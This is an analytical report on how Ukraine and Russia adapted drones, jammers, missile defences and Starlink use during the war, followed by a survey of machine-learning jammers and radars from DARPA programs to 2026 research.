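Ukraine relied on an American squadron to reprogram the jamming pods for its F-16s, but Ukrainian drone crews changed their own equipment, often in their units' workshops. The war therefore allows a comparison between changes made close to the fighting and updates from distant manufacturers, with the same enemy trying to defeat both.

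### Unprotected drones and the first jammers

In late 2022 a Ukrainian unit near Donetsk could fly ordinary Chinese camera drones with almost no interference. One Mavic quadcopter scouted and dropped munitions for six months. Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who later commanded a jamming company, describes this period in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*. In January 2023 the unit moved to a sector where Russian troops were jamming, and within two weeks three of its Mavics were lost or disabled. Pilots began to choose launch sites by signal strength, but near Bakhmut they still often lost a drone on its first flight.

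Ukrainian jammers reached Shutyi's brigade around September 2023. Infantry commanders saw no use for them and passed most to reconnaissance platoons. In December, Russian forces began relentless attacks with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. Eleven hit one position in one day. Commanders then signed requests for jammers "without even reading them", and by early 2024 drivers were seeing drones drop in front of their pickups. The brigade took one to three months to respond, although it had owned some jammers for three months before most commanders wanted them.

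A jammer close to its target has a large advantage. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times as strong. But the jammer has to transmit on a frequency the drone is using.

### New frequencies and control software

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and Australian specialists. Molloy reports that FPV drones operated mainly around 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023. By 2025 their frequencies ranged from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, and neither side's drones stayed in one part of that range for long.

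By the spring of 2024 Russian drones were using anything from 750 to 1,050 megahertz, and Shutyi's standard 900-megahertz jamming module was no longer enough. He needed four or five modules by summer and seven by autumn. A 50-watt transmitter delivers about 1.1 watts per megahertz when it covers only the 47 megahertz between the two old bands, but less than 0.2 when it covers 300 megahertz. Seven such modules needed more electricity than a pickup's generator could supply, and infantry could barely carry them. The jammers needed more hardware, so a new file could not solve the problem.

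Russian trench jammers were also bringing down large numbers of Ukrainian drones. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes how small teams of Ukrainian programmers responded by rewriting the free software that hobbyists use for radio control. The new versions, MILELRS and MILBETA, ran on the same cheap components. They encrypted the pilot's commands, let drones change frequency during flight and could switch to a backup receiver. Once they came into wide use in the spring of 2024, jamming the control link became much less effective.

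Russian forces switched to jamming the video. Unlike the control signal, the video travels from the drone to the pilot, so a jammer can block it by overpowering the signal at the ground station. Analog video is easy to detect and overpower, but it remains common because it has a delay of about 20 milliseconds, compared with 100 for digital video. That difference can decide whether a pilot hits a moving target.

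Ukrainian makers have partly solved the video problem. Some move the signal up to 10–12 gigahertz, where satellite transmissions help hide it. Others pass it through a relay drone so the ground station is less exposed. In January 2026, Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* still found video to be an acute weakness for both sides.

### Drones on a cable

On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, reported a Russian FPV drone that unwound an optical fibre as it flew. The fibre carried the pilot's commands and the video, so there was no radio link to jam.

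Ukrainian engineers copied the idea within a week, according to Molloy. One manufacturer told her that his company had built such a drone in 2022, but fibre then cost $1,000 for 500 metres. At that price, a 10-kilometre spool would have cost $20,000. Large-scale use was not possible until fibre production grew in 2024 and 2025.

Shutyi dates the turning point to the end of 2024. That winter Russian fibre-guided drones overwhelmed Ukrainian supply routes in Russia's Kursk region, and he admits his side had nothing to counter them. By spring Russian FPV drones were reaching 10 kilometres into Ukrainian-held territory, up from 3 a few months earlier. In January 2026 fibre-guided drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50.

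Soldiers fell back on physical defences. They hung nets over roads. They also bought hunting shotguns, because a rifle is nearly useless against a small object moving at 60 kilometres an hour. In wooded parts of Kursk, drone pilots had to fly slowly to keep the fibre-optic cable from snagging on trees, which gave soldiers time to shoot.

Jamming had thus pushed some drone pilots to switch to fibre-optic drones, which have real drawbacks. The spool of fibre is heavy, so the drone carries a smaller charge and turns less easily. But it can fly down a stairwell or into a basement, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal, and it can land beside a road and wait for a vehicle. Its pilot can sit many kilometres away, unlike the bombers in Iraq who went back to command wires and had to stay near their bombs.

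Supply roads were especially vulnerable. In July 2025 a Ukrainian soldier reported that Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, according to *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction*, by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organization.

Jamming still had some value. According to ISW, a Ukrainian brigade in the Kharkiv region told reporters in September 2025 that most Russian FPV drones there still used radio because Russia lacked trained pilots for the fibre-guided ones. Shutyi expects jammers to become like helmets, which are worth wearing but don't guarantee protection.

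### Homing after the link is lost

Another way to counter jamming is to let the drone finish the attack on its own. Between 2024 and 2026, manufacturers on both sides added software that steers the drone towards a target in the camera's picture. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) gives the example of Ukraine's TFL-1. After a person chooses the target, the system can continue the attack if jamming cuts the link.

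Suppose a jammer on a truck can break a drone's link to its pilot within 300 metres. If the pilot marks the truck as its target from 800 metres away, the jammer takes effect too late. To stop the drone, the crew would need to shoot it down or jam it at more than 800 metres, which takes about seven times the power.

Neither Molloy nor Horowitz and colleagues give hit rates with and without this homing, so its effect is hard to judge. Schwennesen and colleagues saw partly autonomous equipment behave inconsistently under interference. A manufacturer's promise that a drone resists jamming may hold only for the conditions in which it was tested. One Ukrainian operator told Molloy that interceptor drones that work entirely without a pilot "are not there yet."

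### Drones against drones

In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit used an FPV drone to destroy a Russian fixed-wing drone for the first time. An instructor had suggested the idea around 2023, but soldiers had thought it impossible. By mid-2024 Ukrainian units were successfully using FPV drones against Russian reconnaissance aircraft, which direct artillery and other drones.

Russia responded by fitting reconnaissance drones with a small receiver that detects an approaching interceptor's radio signal. The drone then takes evasive action automatically and jams the interceptor's video. ISW dates the first of these devices to autumn 2024 and reports that most Supercam drones carried one by September 2025.

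Ukraine also needed a cheap way to stop the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at cities and power stations by the hundred. A Shahed costs about $35,000, a Patriot interceptor missile about $4 million, and an interceptor drone $1,000 to $5,000. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and early in 2026 units were receiving 1,500 a day. Crews depend on radar to find their targets at night or in fog, so the number of Shaheds they can stop depends on radar as well as on the supply of drones.

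Ukraine's defences against long-range drones got much worse before they got better. Just under 100 drones got through in February 2025, but 1,077 did in October, when the interception rate had fallen to 80%, according to KAS, a German political foundation. KAS reports that by March 2026 the monthly number had dropped to 671, and the number of places hit from 979 to 515. An 80% rate implies that Russia launched about 5,400 drones in October. It launched more in later months, so the March rate must have been at least 88%. Molloy puts the rate at 92% in May.

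Interceptor drones now account for a third of the Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine, according to one Ukrainian brigade that specializes in air defence. Ukraine still relies heavily on jammers, guns and conventional missiles.

### How long a cycle lasts

Many specialists have estimated how quickly one side responds to the other. Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst at CNA, surveyed the technology in the summer of 2025 and concluded that both sides developed new drones and defences within two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical and a few weeks possible. Both estimates appear in an article by CEPA, an American think tank, and are expert judgments rather than averages of timed cases.

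The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reports that in 2022 a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months before it was replaced, but by early 2025 it lasted only four to six weeks. Schwennesen and colleagues, citing one manufacturer of naval drones, put the average innovation loop at six months. Another manufacturer told reporters that Ukrainian companies revise their products every week. These figures measure different things and could all be true, since a company may issue many small revisions before it fields one new design.

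The differences affect how much of the time defenders are protected. If a technology lasts five weeks, defenders who need two weeks to counter it have working protection 60% of the time, while those who need three months have none.

A few dated cases provide a check:

| Change | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Russian FPV attacks on Shutyi's brigade, December 2023 | Working jammers on vehicles, early 2024 | 1–3 months |
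| Russian fibre-guided drone, March 2024 | First Ukrainian copies | 1 week |
| First Ukrainian interception by FPV drone, February 2024 | First Russian detectors, autumn 2024 | 7–9 months |
| Same | Detectors on most Supercams, September 2025 | 19 months |
| Russian vehicle attacks under cover of fog, October 2025 | Ukrainian thermal cameras in wide use, about December 2025 | About 2 months |

Interceptions were rare at first, and few commanders would have rushed to respond to a single loss, so the Russian delay was less serious than it looks. Even so, the Russians took far longer to equip their force than to produce the first working countermeasure, as the British had when they fitted new radar to their aircraft in 1943.

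CEPA credits thermal cameras with ending a run of Russian advances in fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. Russia also lost about 35,000 soldiers killed and wounded that month, which could have slowed its advance even without the cameras.

### Workshops instead of a laboratory

In January 2026 Schwennesen and colleagues visited a workshop where soldiers of a Ukrainian strike unit assembled drones, loaded software and added explosives. Pilots told the technicians there what had failed, and the technicians passed the problem to small companies, sometimes through family connections. The technicians also exchanged fixes in closed group chats. Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022 and more than 500 companies producing FPV drones in 2025.

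Russia started more slowly, although a Russian developer proposed an encrypted control link, Kuznechik, in 2023, before Ukraine had its own in wide use. Military procurement officials derided it and kept buying drones with poorly configured civilian radios. Ukrainian operators learned to imitate the control signals and disarm the drones. Kuznechik later performed well in Kursk. Russian engineers have recovered Ukraine's control software and tried to adapt it.

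Russia is better at mass-producing a design once it works. In 2025 its developers put fibre spools on the Molniya, a cheap aircraft made partly of plywood and foam. A drone unit called Rubikon spread new equipment and methods along the front. Russia has innovated as well as copied, and its forces were the first to use fibre-guided drones in significant numbers. Schwennesen and colleagues got much of their information from Ukrainian hosts, who had reason to rate their own inventiveness highly.

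A workshop can act faster than the American laboratory at Eglin because it doesn't need a headquarters to approve its changes. Its soldiers may alter a drone just before take-off. Ukrainian bureaucracy can still cause long delays. A charity director told The Strategist that a mobile drone-repair workshop took nine months to certify, even though her group had written the criteria.

The main drawback of this speed is reduced testing. Eglin's engineers normally test a file before they release it, while a workshop often learns in combat whether a change works. That is acceptable for a drone that costs a few thousand dollars and has nobody aboard, but less so for a jammer that protects a vehicle, because a mistake endangers the crew. Schwennesen and colleagues found operators coping with half-working equipment, often unsure why it was failing.

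Local fixes can also interfere with one another. A unit that changes frequency or switches on an improvised jammer may bring down a neighbour's drones. Some units turn off their jammers to let friendly drones pass, which leaves them open to Russian ones. Others now prefer to intercept enemy video, which shows them what the pilot sees without disturbing anyone's signals. The variety of drones adds to the problem; one brigade told Molloy that it uses 14 kinds of interceptor drone.

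A central laboratory's greatest advantage is in spreading a good fix, at least if units load it. In a hypothetical case, the enemy makes a change every 35 days. A workshop finds a fix in five days, but only 30% of units hear of it before the next change. A laboratory takes 20 days and reaches 80% of units. Averaged over all units, the workshop's fix protects them 26% of the time and the laboratory's 34%. One of Molloy's interviewees, a Ukrainian soldier or specialist, similarly called for lessons from one unit to reach the others quickly.

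### Shells and rockets that steer by satellite

No workshop of this kind supported Western precision weapons. The Excalibur artillery shell and the GMLRS rocket use signals from navigation satellites, which are very weak at ground level and so are easy to jam. Users near Kramatorsk told Schwennesen and colleagues that another American weapon, the Switchblade drone, was "not up to the job", and the researchers report a similar verdict on Excalibur and GMLRS. They conclude that these weapons could not cope with Russian jamming.

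This judgment comes from the field and includes no hit rates, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the weapons lost or how much later changes restored. But soldiers' choices support it. Ukrainian drone crews near the front now assume that satellite navigation won't work, and many short-range FPV drones carry no receiver for it. Their pilots find targets by recognizing the terrain.

Larger drones can recover some accuracy with an antenna that filters out signals from a jammer's direction. These antennas are expensive and need a lot of computing power. Russia fitted foreign-made versions to some of its Shaheds, probably from June 2025. Ukrainian companies also sell systems that navigate by radio beacons on the ground, but beyond 10 kilometres the error usually grows to tens of metres, which may be good enough to find an oil refinery but not to hit a trench.

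### The fall in Patriot interceptions

Ukraine depends on the American Patriot system to stop ballistic missiles, which fall too fast for its cheaper defences. Patriot predicts where an incoming missile will be and sends an interceptor to meet it, so a missile that swerves late in its flight is harder to hit. The manufacturers, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, control Patriot's software.

In August 2025 an American inspector general reported that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently because Russian missiles could now change course, according to TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* cites the same report as saying that Ukraine intercepted one of seven missiles on 28 June, but stopped or suppressed seven of 13 on 9 July.

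The Financial Times then reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025). The altered Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles flew a normal path and then dived steeply or manoeuvred. An air force spokesman quoted in *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (Tyshchenko, 2025) broadly agreed and added that missiles could approach a city from several directions, so one radar couldn't detect them all.

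*What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, a missile researcher's article in Missile Matters, finds the steeper dives plausible. Russian planners could program them without changing hardware, and they leave defenders less time. *Iskander*, from the British defence institute RUSI, considers better decoys a credible alternative, though it has no direct evidence for them. It doubts that larger salvos explain the fall, since Ukraine had often done better against large salvos than small ones.

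The percentages are also a poor measure of Patriot's performance. Ukraine has only a few batteries, and a missile aimed at an undefended town counts as a failure to intercept. Suppose Patriot stops 65% of the missiles aimed at places it defends. If the share of Russian missiles aimed at those places falls from 60% one month to 10% the next, the national interception rate falls from 39% to 6.5%, even though neither the missiles nor Patriot has changed.

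A few nights can change the interception rate a great deal. RUSI counted 67 interceptions out of 179 missiles from June through September, also 37%, but Ukraine made 52 of those interceptions in six engagements and intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 attacks. RUSI's total is also hard to reconcile with the newspaper's figures, because if August was the best month of the summer at 37%, a rate of 6% in September should have pulled the four-month rate well below that. In the first 24 days of October, Ukraine intercepted 14 of 78 missiles, or 18%, which is low but close to the 16% of early 2025.

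The manufacturers use data from Ukraine to improve Patriot, and according to Missile Matters they were almost certainly working on a fix. Firstpost reported that an official had told the Financial Times that such updates often lag behind Russian changes. Neither company has published the date of a fix, so outsiders cannot calculate how long one takes.

By 2026 a shortage of interceptors had become at least as serious as any weakness in the software. Crews once fired two to four at a difficult target. A commander says his unit now tries to use one, according to *Ukrainian Air Force*, an article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi. If each interceptor independently has a 65% chance of hitting, firing two gives an 88% chance of at least one hit.

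*Why do Russian strikes on Kyiv become harder to intercept?* (Polishchuk, 2026) reports that 24 of 28 ballistic and Zircon missiles got through on 2 July 2026. Ukraine needs Patriot to stop both ballistic missiles and the Zircon, a hypersonic missile. On the night of 19 July, Russia launched 35 missiles of these types and six others, and Ukraine shot down 18 in all. Even if those 18 included all six of the others, Ukraine stopped at least 12 of the 35, a much better result than on 2 July. Polishchuk blames the shortage of interceptors for the missiles that get through.

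Ukraine would have needed 126 interceptors to fire two at each of those 63 missiles. The two manufacturers together have been making fewer than 1,000 a year for nearly 20 countries, according to Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026). Better software would make each interceptor more likely to hit, but it wouldn't increase the supply.

### Cutting off Starlink

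Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, had been essential to Ukrainian forces. In November 2025 Russian units began putting its terminals on Molniya drones, which normally flew about 30 kilometres. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that pilots could now steer by live video at much longer ranges, and that ordinary jammers had little effect on the satellite link. It also describes Russian drone attacks in January 2026 on vehicles on a main highway far behind the front. A larger type of drone with Starlink, first seen on 15 January, could reportedly reach 500 kilometres.

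SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals in Ukraine on 1 February, at the Ukrainian government's request. The next day the government decided that only registered and verified terminals could work there. On 5 February it announced that the first batch of approved terminals was working and that Russian terminals were cut off. These measures came about three months after the first reports of Starlink on Molniya drones, but only three weeks after the longer-range drone appeared.

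The government listed its own terminals and SpaceX disconnected the rest, so nobody had to find each Russian terminal first, as a threat library of known enemies would require. SpaceX could also apply the change everywhere at once, without any unit loading a file. But Ukrainian users had to register or lose their connection, and the measure depended on a private company's cooperation.

Early reports suggest that it worked. A Ukrainian brigade in the Zaporizhzhia region saw fewer Russian assaults and FPV flights. Rubikon kept publishing videos of its strikes but stopped saying where they took place, which ISW interprets as a sign of lost range. This last sign is weak, since a unit may have other reasons to hide locations.

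Russian forces adjusted within weeks by using more of what they already had. By 17 February a Ukrainian spokesman in the south was reporting fewer FPV strikes but more glide bombs. Pilots could still steer a distant Shahed by relaying signals through other Shaheds in a mesh network, but this was a clumsier substitute because it required several suitably equipped drones in the air at once. Russia was also testing a communications system in the stratosphere and planning its own satellite network. A Ukrainian commander guessed that Russia would need about six months to find a real alternative.

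### Who kept pace, and when

Attackers on both sides adapted faster than the people trying to jam them. Russian jammers had the advantage in 2023, but in 2024 Ukrainian drones used new software to get past them, and Russian drones used new frequencies to get past Ukrainian jammers. Many drones then switched to control through fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Molloy reports that small drones now cause about 80% of battlefield casualties. Both armies had inventive organizations for adaptation, but these had not given soldiers on either side reliable protection.

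Ukraine's defence against Shaheds weakened for most of 2025 but had regained much of its effectiveness by the spring of 2026, judged by both the interception rate and the number of places hit. The recovery came largely from a new weapon that Ukraine could make in quantity, as well as from better use of old ones. Ukraine's defence against ballistic missiles had made no comparable recovery by July 2026.

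Ukraine made up for a low success rate by launching more weapons, as the bombers in Iraq did. Schwennesen and colleagues cite a December 2025 assessment that fewer than 10% of Ukraine's long-range strike munitions reached their targets. But Ukraine increased its launches from 110 in January 2024 to about 7,000 a month by March 2026. Even at a 5% success rate, that would raise monthly hits from five or six to 350. Some of these drones now carry chaff, like the foil dropped over Hamburg, to get past improving Russian defences, the Kyiv Independent reports. Molloy writes that strikes between January and May 2026 left nearly 40% of Russia's primary refining capacity out of action.

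Horowitz and colleagues judged in June 2026 that Ukraine was fielding drones faster than Russia could develop countermeasures. As evidence, they cite the 78 square miles that Ukraine retook in five days that February, which they attribute largely to its expanded drone operations. Russia lost Starlink in the same month, so the two effects are hard to separate. A month later Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) concluded that Ukraine's layered defences still couldn't protect its troops or its rear. Both can be right, because Ukraine was ahead in attacking with drones but behind in stopping them.

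## Jammers and radars that adapt by machine learning, 2010 to 2026

New drones and defences in Ukraine took weeks or months to appear because people had to notice each enemy change and build an answer. A jammer that did this work itself during the mission could avoid most of the delay. In July 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began looking for such a jammer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010) lists battlefield radios and the mobile phones used to set off roadside bombs among the targets. DARPA wanted jammers to learn new signals in the field before laboratory technicians had finished studying them.

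### A loop inside the aircraft

That program was called Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE). A sister program, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), did the same for aircraft that face unfamiliar radars. DARPA divides ARC's task into four steps: separating the unknown radar's signal from the others around it, working out what threat the radar poses, creating and transmitting a jamming signal, and judging the effect from changes in the radar's behaviour.

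The invented missile radar had a new pulse interval that matched nothing in the library. A jammer of the ARC type might still detect that the radar has just switched on and is holding its beam on the aircraft, which suggests a threat whatever the interval. The jammer transmits noise for a few seconds, then switches to false echoes if the beam stays steady. If the beam starts to wander or goes back to searching, the jammer keeps using the same technique.

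Vedula and colleagues distinguish adaptive from cognitive systems. Engineers who build an adaptive system predict how a known radar's signal might vary and write rules for those cases. One rule might treat a signal as the missile radar if the frequency and pulse width match and the beam stays on the aircraft, even if the interval between pulses doesn't match. The system then uses a response people have already prepared. A cognitive system keeps learning during use, so it can work out a response to a signal nobody planned for.

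A cognitive system still needs people to maintain threat libraries. Vedula and colleagues stress that engineers must train it on library data, and that it works far better with good intelligence about the radars in the area. They compare the ideal system to a team of experienced analysts aboard the aircraft who think as fast as a computer.

### What the DARPA programs showed

BLADE reached flight tests by 2016. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016), a company press release, describes a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, flying for several hours over a government test site. Military radios, mobile phones and data links transmitted test signals below. The system detected, analysed and jammed links that changed their behaviour, and Lockheed Martin says this took "minutes, not months". The company doesn't say how many links the system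 failed to jam, or whether it jammed anything it should have left alone.

Less has been published about ARC's results. BAE Systems' *Revolutionary Electronic Warfare Technology to Detect and Counter Emerging Radar Threats* (2013) announced the company's work on algorithms that existing jammers could run. The company's *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) reported that the algorithms had countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment", where a simulated radar reacts to the jamming and the jammer reacts in turn. The next phase, which brought the contract's total value to $35.5 million, was to test the algorithms against the most advanced American radars. That is a harder test than a simulation, although American radars may not behave like Russian or Chinese ones.

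Paul Tilghman, who managed both programs during testing, predicted that the technology would be available in five to ten years. He said in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that many people had initially called AI in this field impossible or unnecessary. He thought electronic warfare had always been "riding in the back seat" because engineers could not counter an enemy system until it existed.

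DARPA's *BLADE* page now lists the program as complete but doesn't name any equipment in service that uses its results. The clearest public example of a move towards service is the US Navy's EA-18G Growler, a jet built for jamming. *Northrop Grumman wins contract for REAM program* (Laporta, 2018) reports that in April 2018 the Navy gave the company a $7.2 million contract to develop machine-learning algorithms for the aircraft. Almost eight years later, the Navy placed a $60.1 million order with Boeing for an upgrade that includes them, according to *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). The order also covers better receivers, new computers and satellite communications, so its total doesn't show how much the Navy is spending on machine learning.

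Janes describes the upgraded Growler as still in development. The Navy wants it to process unknown signals on its own and to act against hostile radars that change their behaviour. It isn't public how much the algorithms will learn in flight and how much engineers will set beforehand.

The US Air Force has meanwhile tried an intermediate step between reprogramming jammers in the laboratory and having them teach themselves. Angry Kitten is a pod that researchers at Georgia Tech began developing in 2012 to imitate enemy jammers in training. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test* reports that a combat version could be reprogrammed between flights. People still chose the changes, but they could see the results of one flight and try something different on the next.

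Officers responsible for reprogramming have been cautious. Koslov, who set the three-hour goal, said in 2023 that cognitive electronic warfare was more a "buzzword" than a reality, and told Breaking Defense that a box that reprograms itself was "pretty far away". In late 2024 his successor, Fenner, was "not sold yet" on a much more modest use of AI, tools to help engineers on the ground. The Growler order of March 2026 suggests that the Navy now has enough confidence to pay for integration and testing. It is weaker evidence that the algorithms work in combat than an officer's report would be.

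### Learning from each pulse

A radar can use the same kind of learning to avoid a jammer. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a radar that divides each pulse into four parts and sends each part on one of three frequencies, which gives it 81 (3⁴) possible combinations. A jammer on the target also picks a frequency for each part, and it spoils the parts where its choice matches the radar's.

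The radar starts by choosing among the combinations at random. After each pulse it works out a cost for every combination, from 0 for a clear echo to 1 for a useless one. It then lowers the probability of the costly ones:

new weight = old probability × *e*^(−*η* × cost)

Here *η* sets how fast the radar learns. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights turns them back into probabilities.

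In a simpler case, the radar chooses among A, B and C, each with a starting probability of 33%. The jammer blocks A, so A has a loss of 1 and the others 0. If *η* is 0.5, A's probability falls to 23% and the others rise to 38% each. If the jammer blocks A again, A falls to about 16%. After ten such pulses, the radar uses A less than once in 200 pulses.

With standard methods, a radar learns only how well the combination it sent performed. Liu and colleagues' radar also identifies which frequencies the jammer used, so it can calculate how well each of the other 80 combinations would have performed. This technique, which they call action modelling, lets the radar learn far more from each pulse.

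To judge the method, they use regret. This is the radar's total cost minus the total cost of the best single choice in hindsight, judged against the jamming that actually occurred. If the jammer spoiled 40 of 100 pulses, and staying on B throughout would have lost only 25, the regret is 15. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected regret after *N* pulses is at most

2√(*N* × ln *A*)

where *A* is the number of combinations. The full formula adds a small allowance for errors in measuring signal strength. With 81 combinations, the limit works out at 0.42 per pulse after 100 pulses and 0.042 after 10,000. The corresponding limit for a standard method called Exp3 is roughly nine times as high.

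This guarantee doesn't depend on the jammer following any particular rule. But a radar can have low regret and still perform badly. If the jammer always copies the radar's previous frequency, and the radar hops at random among three frequencies, the jammer will spoil about a third of the pulses. Any fixed frequency would also have lost about a third against the same jamming, so the regret is close to zero. A radar that spotted the pattern could avoid repeating a frequency and lose no pulses.

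Liu and colleagues therefore developed a second method, opponent modelling. The radar records what the jammer did after each recent sequence of exchanges, and uses this to predict its next move. They compare the result with the best choice for every individual pulse, which is a much stricter standard. The limit on regret becomes

2√(*N* × *H* × ln *A*)

where *H* is the number of possible recent histories.

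If each side has 81 combinations and the jammer's rule depends on the last two exchanges, *H*, the number of possible histories, is about 43 million. Regret can't exceed one per pulse anyway, so the formula gives no useful bound until the radar has sent some 757 million pulses, which takes almost nine days at the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses a second. If the rule depends only on the radar's own last two pulses, *H* falls to 6,561 and the time to just under two minutes.

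The simulated radar learned much faster than this worst case, probably because only a small share of the possible histories occurred. The table gives the approximate number of pulses each method needed before the echo was consistently about twice as strong as the jamming and noise combined. The figures are averages over 1,000 trials. A deep Q-network is a widely used form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network learns from rewards.

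| Simulated jammer | Exp3 | Deep Q-network | Action modelling | Opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from the same mixture of frequencies every time | 9,000 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 8 |
| Copies set parts of the radar's last two pulses | Not reached | 200,000 | Not reached | 1,200 |
| Favours the commonest frequencies in the last two pulses | Not reached | 1.2 million | Not reached | 2,200 |

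Opponent modelling needed about two seconds of pulses against the last jammer, while the deep Q-network needed 20 minutes. If the jammer changed its rule every minute and the radar started learning again each time, the formula for the protected share of time gives 96% for opponent modelling and zero for the deep Q-network.

However, the method assumes that the jammer follows one fixed rule, and the simulated jammers never changed theirs. It also gives old and new observations equal weight. If the radar has seen the jammer respond to a certain sequence with A 500 times, and the jammer then switches to B, the radar needs 500 examples of B before it rates B as likely as A. Morse and Kimball warned in 1951 against combining results from before and after an enemy change. An enemy who understood the method could have a jammer follow a simple rule until the radar came to rely on it, then abandon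 the rule at a critical moment.

The proof also has a smaller gap. It requires the radar's estimate of the jammer's rule to be correct on average, but for a history the radar has never seen, the method treats all the jammer's options as equally likely, which will usually be wrong.

### Judging success from outside

Liu and colleagues' radar can measure its own echoes to determine whether it has escaped the jamming, but an aircraft jamming an enemy radar cannot see the enemy's screen. If the radar stops transmitting, the jamming may have worked, or its crew may have handed the target to another radar and switched off to avoid a missile. The jammer's learning algorithm would treat both cases the same way.

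An enemy could mislead a jammer that learns from how the radar beam moves. The radar crew might let the beam wander when the aircraft used an ineffective type of jamming and hold it steady when the aircraft used an effective one, so the jammer would learn to prefer the ineffective type. The Germans fooled the British in a similar way in 1940 by switching on decoy beams for them to jam.

Tilghman argued that electronic warfare is a good place to give AI autonomy, because a bad decision does little damage and the system can correct it almost immediately. That is true of some mistakes. If noise fails and the jammer switches to false echoes two seconds later, the aircraft may have lost very little. But the jammer can correct only the mistakes it detects, and it may not detect that it has cut off a friendly radio. It also can't undo a transmission that has revealed the aircraft's position.

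A system that learns in flight is also harder to test than a mission data file. Engineers at Eglin can check a file against a set of signals and know that the same file will fly, but a system that learns may behave differently by the end of the mission from the version they tested. Karen Haigh and Julia Andrusenko warn, in a textbook that Vedula and colleagues cite, that methods for validating software haven't caught up with such systems.

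Good training data are scarce too. Haigh and Andrusenko estimate that collecting and preparing data makes up 80% of the work on any machine-learning system. Recordings of enemy signals are often poor, old or unlabelled, and each type of aircraft measures signals slightly differently. An Air Force tool that compares radar modes makes so many errors with recorded signals that analysts have to correct the results by hand. Vedula and colleagues point out that engineers could build some cognitive systems from rules supplied by experts, which would need less data but might be less capable.

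They recommend using learning systems first on stored recordings and in surveillance and jamming aircraft, where they could support people, before putting them in fighters. DARPA has also paid for a better way to test such systems. *DRBE develops largest real time EW test range* describes a very fast computer that simulates many radars and jammers reacting to one another in real time, with the first system due at a Navy laboratory in late 2025. This should expose many faults before combat, but programmers have to supply the simulated enemy's behaviour, and they may not think of the trick that a real enemy will use.

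### Fooling a learned classifier

An enemy may also be able to fool the part of a system that recognizes signals. Some experimental radars use neural networks to identify the type of jamming they face, so they can choose a suitable defence. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that slight changes to a jamming signal could make such networks misidentify it. The changes often fooled networks other than those used to design them, which suggests that keeping a network's design secret gives only limited protection.

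The researchers, at a Chinese military university, showed this only in simulation. They acknowledge that their method is too slow for real combat and that they haven't tested it with signals sent through the air. Some types of jamming were also harder to disguise than others. The result is a reason to test classifiers against deliberate deception before relying on them, but it doesn't show that anyone can already fool a radar in service.

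An analyst can read two overlapping entries in an ordinary threat library and correct them. It is much harder to find out why a neural network has confused two signals, and retraining the network to fix one error may introduce others.

### Two imagined missions

Vedula and colleagues assessed the value of faster reprogramming by comparing three ways of handling two hypothetical crises: the present process, rapid file updates near the fighting, and cognitive systems on every aircraft.

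In the first, a NATO force has to destroy the air defences in Kaliningrad, a heavily defended Russian territory on the Baltic. Some of the radars' wartime behaviour may appear for the first time during the opening strikes. The researchers think no update would arrive in time under the present process. Even a finished file could take days to load and would put each aircraft out of action for several hours. Commanders would probably send more surveillance aircraft instead, which would have to stay far away or risk being shot down.

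The second crisis takes place in the Arctic. Merchant ships refuse to pay Russian fees for using the sea route along Russia's northern coast, and intense interference then strands them. Norwegian and American forces preparing a rescue detect signals that may come from missile radars, or may be fakes meant to scare them off or lure them into danger.

| | Present process | Rapid file updates | Cognitive systems |
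|---|---|---|---|
| Kaliningrad: best speed | Days | Minutes | Seconds |
| Kaliningrad: accuracy | Low, because updates don't arrive | Better, but only for small changes in a threat | Improves continuously |
| Arctic: best speed | No useful update | Not feasible with the region's sparse infrastructure | Seconds |
| Arctic: accuracy | Depends on files loaded beforehand | No useful update | Improves continuously |

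Cognitive systems do best in both cases, but the researchers wrote the scenarios and assumed that the systems would work as intended. They didn't run a simulation or measure any equipment. The comparison shows how useful such systems would be if engineers could build them. The researchers add that an enemy might attack the AI.

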